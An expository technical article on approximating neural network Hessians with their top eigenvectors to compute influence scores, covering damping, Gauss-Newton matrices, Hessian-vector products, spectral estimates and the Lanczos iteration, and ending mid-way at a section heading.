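# Low-rank eigenspace approximations of neural network Hessians for influence scores

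## What an influence score needs from the Hessian

An influence score estimates how much one training example affects one piece of a model's behaviour. Suppose an image classifier mistakes a dog for a fish. Some of its training images may have contributed to the mistake, and the direct way to find them is to delete an image, retrain the model and see whether the mistake changes. This requires one full training run per image, which is impractical for a dataset of millions. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that strongly affect a regression, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought them to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Researchers now apply them to language models too. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues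 (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without particular facts and grammatical constructions. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, though they did not always contain the fact or construction.

An influence score requires two gradients and the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move in any direction. For a modern network, H is far too large to store, so one family of methods finds the few directions in which the loss curves most and computes the score using only those directions.

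### Deriving the score

The network has p parameters, θ. The loss on an example z is L(z, θ), and the average loss over the n training examples is J(θ). We assume for now that training ended at a true minimum θ* of J. The query measurement m(θ) is the number we want to explain, such as the loss on a test sentence or a classifier's margin for the correct class.

Now take a small weight ε away from one training example z. Training would then minimise J(θ) − εL(z, θ), and setting ε = 1/n removes the example altogether. The new minimum should lie close to the old one, so call it θ* + d and expand:

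J(θ* + d) − εL(z, θ* + d) ≈ constant + ½ dᵀHd − ε gᵀd

Here g is the gradient of the loss on z at θ*. J adds no first-order term because its gradient is zero at a minimum. We can ignore the curvature of the single example's loss because that term contains a factor of ε as well as two factors of d. The remaining quadratic in d has its minimum where Hd = εg, so d = εH⁻¹g. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) treats the removal of an example as this same quadratic problem.

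The last step is the chain rule. If q is the gradient of the measurement m at θ*, moving the parameters by d changes the measurement by about qᵀd, which is ε times

influence score = qᵀ H⁻¹ g

The score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. When m is the loss on the query, a positive score means that removing z would raise that loss, so z was helping. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they add weight to the example instead of removing it, so it helps to check which convention each codebase follows before comparing their scores.

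For example, a model with one parameter θ can be fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss ½(θ − x)² on each. The average loss is lowest at θ = 4, the mean, and H is 1. For x = 10 the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that deleting this number moves θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so θ actually moves by −2. The prediction is off because the formula assumes the deleted number has a small weight, and here it is a quarter of the data. With a million numbers, the prediction would be off by one part in a million.

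Without H⁻¹, an influence score is just the dot product of the two gradients, and it can have the wrong sign. Koh and Liang showed this with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. The dot product scored every training image with the test image's label as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, but many of the images that were actually harmful shared the test image's label.

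### Where neural networks break the conditions

The derivation assumed that θ* is a minimum of J and that every eigenvalue of H is positive, so that H is invertible and J curves upward in every direction at θ*. Regularised logistic regression meets both conditions, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition because, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, developers rarely train them to convergence and their loss landscapes are often singular or negatively curved.

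Inverting a Hessian with a zero eigenvalue means dividing by zero. If an eigenvalue is negative, the surface falls without limit in some direction, so it has no minimum. If training stopped early, the gradient of J is not zero, and the first-order term dropped above returns. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, redo the derivation without assuming convexity or convergence. They add a term to the training gradient, the Hessian of the single example's loss times the step that further training would have taken anyway. Earlier work ignores this term on the grounds that a nearly converged model would barely move.

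The first of the two parts of the usual repair is damping, which adds a positive constant δ to every eigenvalue and inverts H + δI, where I is the identity matrix. This is the same as adding a penalty of (δ/2)‖d‖² to the quadratic, which discourages large parameter changes. The damped quadratic has a unique minimum only if δ exceeds the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue, which Wei and colleagues explicitly assume. Koh and Liang used δ = 0.01 on a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 steps, and the predicted changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

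The second part is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. A network turns parameters into outputs, and the loss turns outputs into a number. Differentiating twice through both stages splits the Hessian into H = G + R, with

G = average over training examples of AᵀCA

where A holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and C holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The residual R collects the network's own second derivatives, each weighted by the slope of the loss in that output. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, C has no negative eigenvalues and so G has none either. Any δ above zero then makes G + δI invertible. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, a 2026 paper on scoring groups of examples, calls the damped Gauss-Newton matrix standard practice.

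*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations in which dropping R changes the Hessian little. In the first, the model predicts every training example almost perfectly, so the slopes that weight R are close to zero. In the second, the network is wide enough to behave almost linearly in its parameters, so the second derivatives in R are close to zero. Outside those cases, R can contain substantial curvature, both positive and negative.

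These repairs change what the score estimates. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) identified the new target, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the result of raising the trained model's loss on z while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to where they were. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they deleted random training examples one at a time and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the measured ones. For a small fully connected network, the scores had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the PBRF. For the deeper ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. They used only 20 deletions per model, so the exact values are uncertain, but the small sample doesn't explain such a wide gap. A damped score therefore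 probably won't give the literal effect of deleting one example. The PBRF may serve just as well for finding influential or mislabeled examples, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge in language models, names it as the quantity its scores approximate.

### Multiplying by a matrix nobody can store

H has p² entries. The largest model that Schioppa and colleagues computed influence scores for, a Vision Transformer image classifier, has 300 million parameters. Its Hessian has 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would take about 360 petabytes to store as 32-bit numbers, or half that if we exploit the symmetry of H. A gradient of the same model takes 1.2 gigabytes. The convolutional network in Koh and Liang's damping test had only 2,616 parameters, so its Hessian would take about 27 megabytes.

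One can multiply H by a vector v without computing H itself. The Hessian is the derivative of the gradient, so Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. It is also the gradient of a single number, the dot product of the gradient with v. For the function θ₁²θ₂, the gradient is (2θ₁θ₂, θ₁²). With v = (1, 0), the dot product is 2θ₁θ₂, and its gradient is (2θ₂, 2θ₁), the first column of the Hessian. Hv is called a Hessian-vector product, or HVP. Automatic differentiation, which deep learning libraries already use for gradients, computes it exactly up to rounding.

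An HVP can be computed in more than one way. Reverse-over-reverse runs backpropagation twice, the second time through the dot product of the gradient and v. Forward-over-reverse runs it once and carries the derivative along v through the same computation. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends forward-over-reverse, mainly because it needs less memory. *Rod Flow* (2026) estimates that it takes roughly as much computation as two gradients, with memory proportional to p. In a benchmark from ICLR Blogposts, however, an HVP took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX library, and four to five times as long in PyTorch for two transformer models.

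HVPs make multiplication by H practical, but the score needs multiplication by H⁻¹. Rebuilding H one column at a time would take 300 million HVPs for the Vision Transformer and would not solve the storage problem. The established alternatives are Kronecker-factored approximations and iterative solvers. Kronecker-factored approximations (K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC) replace each layer's block of G with a product of two small matrices that are quick to invert. Iterative solvers approximate H⁻¹q for one query through a long series of HVPs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a standard solver may need thousands of iterations. A solver also has to start again for every new query, whereas low-rank methods use HVPs once to find eigenvectors of H and reuse those eigenvectors for every query.

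### The score, one direction at a time

Because H is symmetric, it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors e_i of length one, each with an eigenvalue λ_i that gives the curvature of the loss along e_i. Number them from the largest absolute value down. Multiplying a vector by H stretches its component along e_i by λ_i, and multiplying by H⁻¹ divides that component by λ_i. The score therefore becomes a sum:

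qᵀH⁻¹g = Σ_i (q·e_i)(g·e_i) / λ_i

With damping, the denominator is λ_i + δ. No term depends on any other, so one can keep k terms and store only their eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

The difficulty is choosing which k eigenvectors to keep. Repeated multiplication by H amplifies the directions with large eigenvalues, so HVPs find them easily, and they also give the best rank-k approximation of H. But these directions have the least weight in H⁻¹, where a direction with curvature 100 gets a weight of 0.01 and one with curvature 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Koh and Liang explain that when a training gradient points along a direction of little variation, moving the parameters that way barely raises the loss on the other examples, so those examples do little to limit the change.

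The weights alone overstate the problem, because gradients tend to be larger along sharply curved directions. For cross-entropy, G is the average of gradient times gradient-transpose, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The mean squared component of such a gradient along an eigenvector of G is therefore that eigenvector's eigenvalue, λ_i, so a typical component is about √λ_i.

| Curvature λ_i | Query component | Training component | Term with δ = 0 | Term with δ = 0.1 |
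|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Without damping, the flattest direction counts for as much as the steepest. A large network has a few steep directions and far more nearly flat ones, so the flat ones could easily dominate the sum, even though their terms vary in sign and partly cancel. Damping shrinks these terms, so the top eigenspace may be a reasonable summary. The flat directions' remaining contribution depends on δ and on how many of them there are.

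Schioppa and colleagues give another argument for leaving out the flat directions. In practice, one estimates H from a sample of the data, which adds noise. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the variance it causes in H⁻¹g along e_i is proportional to 1/λ_i², so the terms with the smallest eigenvalues are the least reliable. This does not show that the true values of those terms are small, and Wang and colleagues found that scores restricted to high-curvature directions predicted the results of retraining less well.

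### The linear datamodeling score

Settling such disputes requires a measure of how good a set of scores is. Deleting single examples is a poor test because one example usually changes a model less than a different random seed does. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is based on removing many examples at once. To compute it, we draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size, train a new model on each, and record the query measurement for every model. We then predict each measurement by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset, with the sign set so that a positive score means the example's presence raises the measurement. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured values, averaged over queries.

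Take four training examples with scores A = 3, B = 1, C = −2 and D = 0, and four subsets of two.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured margin after retraining | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| A, D | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| B, C | −1 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |

The prediction swaps the top two subsets and ranks the others correctly, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. The correlation depends only on the order, so multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change it. Real tests require much more computation. Wang and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and repeated the training with different seeds. For the language model GPT-2, this meant fine-tuning 1,000 models. Their improved solver reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, so a score near that is good for a single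 trained model.

Hong and colleagues used the LDS to test whether a more accurate Hessian gives better scores. They trained fully connected networks on 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, small enough to compute H in full, and then replaced H with successively coarser approximations, first G, then G's layer-by-layer blocks, then EK-FAC and K-FAC. The LDS generally fell as the approximations got coarser. Replacing H with G mattered most early in training. After 10 passes through the data, it accounted for only 3.5% of the total error in the matrix but 72% of the total loss in LDS. After 1,000 passes, its share of the loss was 5%. All of their inverses, including the one for the full Hessian, set to zero every direction with an eigenvalue smaller than 10⁻⁴ in absolute value, so the experiment doesn't show what those directions would have added.

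## Measuring the spectrum before truncating it

A low-rank influence score drops or simplifies every direction outside the top eigenspace, so it makes sense to estimate the eigenvalues of those directions first. Two networks can have the same ten largest eigenvalues while their remaining eigenvalues differ a thousandfold. Computing every eigenvalue of a Hessian with 9 × 10¹⁶ entries is infeasible, but a rough histogram takes only tens to hundreds of Hessian-vector products. It shows whether a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, how quickly the others shrink, and whether any negative eigenvalues are large in magnitude.

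### A histogram from random start vectors

The method starts from a random vector v of length one. Its squared components along the eigenvectors, (v·e_i)², add up to one, and because a random vector favours no direction, each of them averages 1/p. A single HVP then gives

vᵀHv = Σ_i λ_i (v·e_i)²

which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with weights that are equal in expectation. Further products give the same average for λ_i², λ_i³ and so on. These are the moments of the eigenvalue distribution, and enough of them pin down its shape.

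Stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ) uses Hessian-vector products (HVPs) to estimate a histogram of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It runs m steps of the Lanczos iteration from a start vector v, with one HVP per step, to produce an m by m matrix small enough to diagonalise. The eigenvalues of this matrix, called Ritz values, give the positions in the histogram, and the squared first entries of its eigenvectors give the weights. A Ritz value of 0.3 with a weight of 0.02 means that roughly 2% of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie near 0.3. *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training language models with low-precision weights, combines the results from several start vectors and can smooth them with a Gaussian curve. It computes the HVPs using the loss on 200,000 training tokens.

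Suppose a matrix with a million rows has ten eigenvalues of 100 and all the others equal 0.01. Because there are only two distinct values, two Lanczos steps find both exactly. With a single random start vector, however, the estimated weight on 100 is a sum of just ten random squares, so the estimated count typically misses the true ten by four or five. The count of small eigenvalues misses by the same amount, but out of 999,990. SLQ therefore locates outliers accurately but counts them poorly, while a single start vector is enough for the bulk. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* that one random vector was enough in practice, and that extra computation was better used for more steps.

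As a rule of thumb, Meterez and colleagues put the smallest eigenvalue that Lanczos resolves in m steps at about λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Their 1,200 steps therefore resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than λ₁. Ten steps resolve only those down to about a hundredth of λ₁, and smaller ones merge near zero. Large negative eigenvalues roughly halve the useful number of steps, because Lanczos has to find both ends of the spectrum before the middle. Smoothing can also make a plot show negative eigenvalues for a matrix that has none, because a Gaussian curve centred just above zero puts some of its weight below zero.

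Numerical errors can also create or hide outliers. With rounding, Lanczos produces spurious copies of eigenvalues it has already found, called ghosts, which can be mistaken for extra outliers. Granziol and Juarev (2026) describe a second problem in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. They spread very large models over many GPUs and replace the exact HVP with the difference between the gradients at θ + εv and θ − εv, divided by 2ε. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, isolated outliers appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the outliers vanished and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. If this kind of HVP shows no gap, the choice of ε may be the reason, so it is worth repeating the measurement with other values.

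In two studies, the size of the data sample had little effect on the measured spectrum. Meterez and colleagues got nearly the same Gauss-Newton spectrum from 10 million tokens as from 100 million, and Granziol and Juarev found that a sample thirty times larger made no meaningful difference on Pythia-160M.

### The trace and the largest eigenvalue

Estimating the trace and the largest eigenvalue takes much less computation than estimating a histogram of the eigenvalues. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, needs only a handful of random unit vectors v, because p times vᵀHv equals the trace on average. For the largest eigenvalue, one can use a random matrix Φ to compress H to a d by d sketch, ΦHΦᵀ, and diagonalise it. The many small eigenvalues of H together raise every eigenvalue of the sketch by about the trace divided by d, so one subtracts that amount. This correction works well for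 the largest eigenvalue, but small eigenvalues can't be distinguished from the sketch's noise.

*Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) measures both numbers for the Gauss-Newton matrix of two image classifiers and three language models. It reports the trace per parameter, which is the average eigenvalue. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's values.

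| Model | Parameters | Average eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Trace ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 1.32 × 10⁻³ | 270 | 14,500 | 54 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 8.17 × 10⁻⁴ | 470 | 20,400 | 43 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 9.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 780 | 12,100 | 15 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 5.69 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,600 | 39,800 | 25 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 8.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 5,600 | 573,000 | 102 |

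The top direction has less than 2% of the trace in ResNet-18 and about 1% in Mistral, even though the largest eigenvalue is between 200,000 and 280 million times the average across the models. A large ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that a low-rank method will capture most of the trace. The last column is the smallest number of directions that could contain the whole trace, and the true number is higher because the eigenvalues fall off. Llama-1 and Mistral are the same size, but their traces differ by a factor of 14, so a rank or damping constant that suits one may not suit the other.

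Neither number determines the shape of the spectrum. ResNet-18's figures would fit a network with 54 directions of curvature 270 and zero curvature in the rest, where truncation would be harmless. They would also fit one direction of curvature 270 and eleven million of about 0.0013, where truncation would discard 98% of the trace. A histogram of the eigenvalues is needed to find out which is closer to the truth.

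### Why classifiers have outliers

The bulk-and-outlier picture comes from studies of image classifiers. In papers from 2016 and 2017, Sagun and colleagues calculated exact eigenvalues for small networks and found a few large positive ones, about one per class, above a mass of eigenvalues near zero. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) used SLQ on larger vision models, with about 90 Lanczos steps. They linked the outliers to slower optimisation and to the absence of normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values. Both groups also saw the negative eigenvalues fade during training.

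The outlier eigenvalues come from the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, G. When gradients are computed with labels sampled from the model's predictions, each eigenvalue of G is the mean square of their components along its eigenvector. The gradients for different labels cancel on average, but their squared components can't, so a direction has a large eigenvalue when many gradients have large components along it, whatever their sign.

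Suppose each gradient is the sum of a shared unit vector with a random sign and its own random unit vector, spread over 10,000 directions. The shared part produces one eigenvalue of about 1, and the individual parts produce 10,000 eigenvalues of about 0.0001. On a plot, the small eigenvalues would look negligible next to the large one, but together they make up half the trace.

In a classifier, the gradients' shared structure depends mostly on class. In papers from 2018 to 2020, Papyan groups the gradients by the example's true class and by the label used to compute the gradient. With K classes, averaging over the wrong labels gives K mean gradients, one per true class, and these produce K outlier eigenvalues. The averages for each pairing of a true class with a wrong label produce up to K(K − 1) smaller eigenvalues, which lie between the outliers and the bulk. Variation among examples within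 each pairing produces the bulk. Meterez and colleagues connect the outliers to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to map all examples of a class to nearly the same internal representation.

It is unclear whether the Hessian has K or K − 1 outlier eigenvalues, though the difference hardly matters for choosing a rank. Adding the same number to all K output scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the matrix C inside G has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. That would suggest K − 1 outliers if every example moved the outputs in the same way. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, could not determine the number from the spectrum alone. They also tracked how much the top eigenspace changed during training on ten-class data, and found that it began to be less stable when they enlarged it from nine dimensions to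 ten. In their simplest model, however, which has two classes and places all examples of a class at the same point, the Hessian has exactly two nonzero eigenvalues.

### Language models: a larger head and a heavier tail

A language model is also a classifier. It chooses the next token at each position, so it has as many classes as tokens in its vocabulary, and the head of its spectrum should be correspondingly large. Meterez and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million non-embedding parameters and a small vocabulary of 8,192 on 3 billion tokens. After training with batches of 1 or 64 sequences, the spectrum had a break at an index of about 8,192, matching the vocabulary size. The eigenvectors above the break lay largely in the unembedding layer, which converts the model's final internal state into a score for every token. The break disappeared with batches of 1,024. They attribute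 the disappearance to the optimiser, Adam, which rescales each parameter by the recent size of its gradients. They measured curvature in both the raw and the rescaled coordinates.

This is awkward for a low-rank method. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a head of that kind would take some 50,000 eigenvectors, each with one entry per model parameter. *HessFormer* (2025) describes software that estimates hundreds of leading eigenvalues for a 70-billion-parameter model on a single machine, which is still far short of 50,000. Computing the whole head might also only give a detailed account of one layer. Farther down the spectrum, the eigenvectors spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to each type's parameter count.

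Fine-tuning on a task with few labels could in principle give a text model the small group of outlier eigenvalues seen in image classifiers. Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, tested this on RoBERTa with a three-label task about whether one sentence follows from another. He sketched the vectors down to about a million entries each, which let him run about 1,000 steps, and counted as an outlier any eigenvalue above 20% of the largest. The K − 1 rule predicts two outliers, but RoBERTa had six, even though it has normalisation layers. The 20% threshold is a convention, so the exact count shouldn't carry much weight, but a user who set the rank to the number of classes would have kept only three of the six.

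Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvalues below the head follow a power law with no further gap. The i-th eigenvalue falls roughly as i^(−α), with α about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. The exponent was the same for every batch size and with or without Adam's rescaling. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported power laws in well-trained convolutional networks and language models, and presented them as a correction to the view that the spectrum consists of a few large eigenvalues and many near zero.

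With an exponent of α = 0.96, eigenvalues ten times farther down the list are about nine times smaller, but there are ten times as many of them. Directions 1,000,001 to 10,000,000 therefore add slightly more to the trace than directions 100,001 to 1,000,000. As long as the power law holds, there is no cutoff after which the remaining eigenvalues sum to a negligible amount.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) made another measurement for *LoRIF*, a method that stores compressed training gradients and uses them to compute influence scores. For each layer type, they stacked the compressed gradients of 100,000 examples into a matrix and measured what share of its variance the top singular directions explain. That share corresponds to a share of the trace.

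| Model | Layer type | Compressed dimensions | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | attention | 1,152 | 49% | 67% | 83% |
| GPT2-small | MLP | 2,304 | 42% | 60% | 79% |
| OLMo-3-7B | attention | 1,024 | 43% | 59% | 77% |
| OLMo-3-7B | MLP | 2,752 | 36% | 52% | 72% |
| Apertus-70B | attention | 576 | 77% | 84% | 91% |
| Apertus-70B | MLP | 5,376 | 53% | 66% | 81% |

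The spectra are only moderately concentrated. In OLMo's MLP layers, keeping half of the directions still loses 28% of the variance. Apertus loses less, but Li and colleagues don't attribute this to its size, since its architecture, data and compression also differ. The percentages refer to a few thousand compressed dimensions per layer, not the billions of parameters, so one cannot convert them into a rank for the full Hessian.

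Li and colleagues nevertheless found that the LDS levels off well before full rank. They explain that the inverse needs little correction in the weak directions, and that training gradients have only small components there. But their formula keeps the weak directions and assigns each a curvature of δ, so the result supports a low-rank approximation with damping and doesn't show that one could delete those directions.

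### Where negative eigenvalues stay large

Earlier work found that negative eigenvalues fade during training, but this does not always hold. If a large negative eigenvalue remains, the damping term δ must be larger than its magnitude, and ranking eigenvalues by absolute value includes it in the top eigenspace.

The Hessians of language models often have large negative eigenvalues. In the model Meterez and colleagues trained with batches of 64, the largest negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in Adam's coordinates were as large in magnitude as the positive ones. With batches of 1,024, they were much larger. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first half of each MLP block. The suspected cause is neurons that almost never activate. Because their gradients are nearly always zero, Adam's rescaling divides by numbers close to zero and inflates the curvature. If this is right, the extreme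 values are partly a product of the coordinates. A score built from the raw Hessian would still have the problem in a milder form, because that matrix also had negative eigenvalues.

Granziol and Juarev computed the raw Hessian of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a set of Wikipedia articles and reported very large negative eigenvalues. They interpreted these as a sign that the model had not memorised the articles, because directions of steep descent remained. They used ten Lanczos steps and sequences of 64 tokens, and they call the plot only indicative. Ten steps are usually enough to detect an extreme eigenvalue but give little information about how many there are. Influence scores use the Hessian of the training loss, which may differ from the one measured here because the articles may not resemble the model's training data.

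Schioppa tracked the ratio of the largest negative to the largest positive Hessian eigenvalue during fine-tuning. The ratio shrank in GPT-2 Large and in BART, a summarisation model, but stayed higher in RoBERTa. One therefore has to measure it for each model or switch to the Gauss-Newton matrix. Switching makes little difference to the outlier eigenvalues, since Meterez and colleagues found that the raw Gauss-Newton matrix and Hessian agreed in the head of the spectrum at every batch size. In the tail, the two matrices agreed best at the largest batch sizes.

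### Does the gradient lie in the top eigenspace?

The most encouraging evidence for low-rank methods comes from "Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace" by Gur-Ari and colleagues. They measured what fraction of the squared length of the full training loss gradient lay in the span of the Hessian's top K eigenvectors. For a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, and for a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on small photographs, the fraction started low and soon rose close to 1. After about 100 training steps, this span changed little, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

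Song and colleagues found in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024) that training only in the top eigenspace does not work nearly as well as ordinary training, even when nearly all of the gradient lies in those ten directions. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that the loss stops falling if every update to a partly trained network is projected onto the top eigenspace, but falls just as it does in ordinary training if that eigenspace is removed from every update.

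Later experiments gave similar results. In *BSFA* (2025), training speed depended strongly on the size of the bulk updates and barely on the size of the updates inside the top eigenspace. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the finding to training on several machines that periodically average their models. Training stalled or diverged when updates were confined to the top eigenspace, but kept pace with normal training when they were confined to the bulk.

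A two-parameter example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the loss is ½(100x² + y²), and training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.02. The gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along the steep direction x. Steps along x alone move x back and forth between 0.1 and −0.1, so the loss stays at 1. Steps along y alone shrink y by 2% each time and bring the loss down towards 0.5, the same value that training on both parameters approaches. The learning rate here is the largest that doesn't make x diverge. This is realistic, since Meterez and colleagues found that most of their training ran within a factor of two of such a limit.

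Gradient alignment is a poor guide to influence scores. In the same example, the gradient's undamped score with itself is 10²/100 + 1²/1 = 2. The steep direction accounts for 99% of the gradient's squared length but only half of this score.

Meterez and colleagues measured the corresponding terms, (g·e_i)²/λ_i, where g is the gradient of the whole loss in Adam's coordinates. In the tail of the Gauss-Newton spectrum, the terms shrink only as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2). Each tenfold range of directions therefore adds six to eight times as much as the range before it, so without damping the tail would contribute far more than the head. Damping would shrink the later terms a great deal, and the measurement used the average gradient rather than the gradient of a single example.

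In language models, the gradient may not align closely with the Hessian's outlier directions. During Schioppa's fine-tuning runs, these directions accounted for 27% of the gradient in RoBERTa, 35% in GPT-2 Large and 8% in BART.

A small experiment by Klochkov and Liu hints at what the flatter directions contain. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and compared all twenty using the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, once by the normalised dot product of gradients and once by normalised influence scores with δ = 5. Unrelated sentences generally looked less alike under the influence scores, so the paraphrases stood out more clearly. Klochkov and Liu suggest that steep directions encode general features of language, such as sentence structure, and flat ones encode more specific content. Twenty sentences are too few to establish this, but it is what one would expect if the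 directions shared by all gradients are the ones with high curvature.

### Checks to run before choosing a rank

To check for a gap in the spectrum, one can run SLQ with as many steps as memory allows and plot the eigenvalues against their index on log-log axes. If the curve drops sharply after some index, that index is a natural choice for k, and the top-k eigenspace will probably be stable. If the curve is a straight line, there is no natural cutoff, and the choice of k depends on memory and δ. The absence of a gap is believable only if a second run with more steps and, for gradient-difference HVPs, a different ε also shows none.

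Subtracting the top k eigenvalues from an estimate of the trace, which takes only a few random vectors, gives the part of the trace that lies in the bulk. This is safest with the Gauss-Newton matrix, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace of H. Sometimes the trace and the largest eigenvalue are enough to show that the bulk is large, without computing any eigenvectors. Mistral's largest eigenvalue is about 5,600 and its trace is 573,000, so the top 50 eigenvalues add up to at most about 280,000, and more than half of the trace lies in the bulk.

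The number of eigenvalues above the damping δ can't exceed the trace divided by δ. With δ = 5, that is at most 2,900 of ResNet-18's eleven million eigenvalues and at most 115,000 of Mistral's seven billion. With δ = 0.01, the limit for ResNet-18 rises to about 1.5 million. Where an eigenvalue λ_i is far below δ, replacing λ_i + δ with δ changes almost nothing. This supports approximating the Hessian as a low-rank matrix plus damping, but it doesn't support truncation, which drops these directions even though the damped inverse gives them the most weight, nearly 1/δ each.

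Directions that each look negligible can still add up to a large total. For a gradient whose label comes from the model's own predictions, direction i adds λ_i/(λ_i + δ) to the average self-influence, and the sum of these terms is the effective dimension. Each term is below 1, so Mistral's top 50 directions add less than 50 in total. The trace and the largest eigenvalue are enough to show that the other directions add at least 52, and with δ = 5 they could add as much as 113,000.

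## Finding the top eigenvectors with Lanczos and Arnoldi iterations

The Lanczos iteration used for the eigenvalue histograms can also produce the eigenvectors that an influence score needs, but with more care. A histogram is still useful if its values are slightly off or if one outlier appears twice. An inaccurate or repeated eigenvector changes an influence score, because the score counts each eigenvector as a separate direction. The related Arnoldi iteration does more arithmetic per step and avoids some of these errors.

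### From a random vector to eigenvectors

Both iterations use H only through HVPs. They work as follows:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length one. Call it q₁.
2. Compute Hq₁ with one HVP.
3. Subtract the part of Hq₁ that lies along q₁ and scale the remainder to length one. This is q₂.
4. Repeat with q₂, q₃ and so on for m steps, making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
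5. Put the numbers q_iᵀHq_j into an m by m matrix T. They are already available from the subtractions.
6. Diagonalise T. For each eigenvalue θ with eigenvector y, compute u = y₁q₁ + … + y_m q_m.

The result (θ, u) is a Ritz pair, where θ estimates an eigenvalue of H and u, which has one entry per model parameter, estimates the corresponding eigenvector. The vectors q₁ to q_m span the Krylov subspace, which contains every linear combination of q₁, Hq₁, H²q₁ and so on up to H^(m−1)q₁. Chen (2024), in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*, recommends alternating between multiplying by H and making the vectors perpendicular, because if all the products are computed first, they soon point in nearly the same direction and rounding errors obscure the differences.

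The matrix H = diag(10, 1, 0.1) has the three coordinate axes as its eigenvectors. If Lanczos starts from q₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, the product Hq₁ is (10, 1, 0.1)/√3, and its component along q₁ is 11.1/3 = 3.70. Subtracting 3.70q₁ leaves (6.3, −2.7, −3.6)/√3. Dividing this by its length, 4.47, gives q₂ ≈ (0.81, −0.35, −0.46). A second HVP gives q₂ᵀHq₂ = 6.76. T therefore has 3.70 and 6.76 on its diagonal and 4.47 in both off-diagonal entries.

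The eigenvalues of T are about 9.96 and 0.51. The eigenvector for 9.96 is about (0.58, 0.81), so the corresponding Ritz vector is 0.58q₁ + 0.81q₂, or about (0.998, 0.052, −0.043). This is less than four degrees from the true eigenvector (1, 0, 0). The other Ritz vector, about (0.00, 0.67, 0.74), mixes the two remaining eigenvectors almost equally, and its Ritz value of 0.51 lies between their eigenvalues, 1 and 0.1. A third step would give all three eigenpairs exactly, because the Krylov subspace would then be the whole space.

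### Why the largest eigenvalues come first

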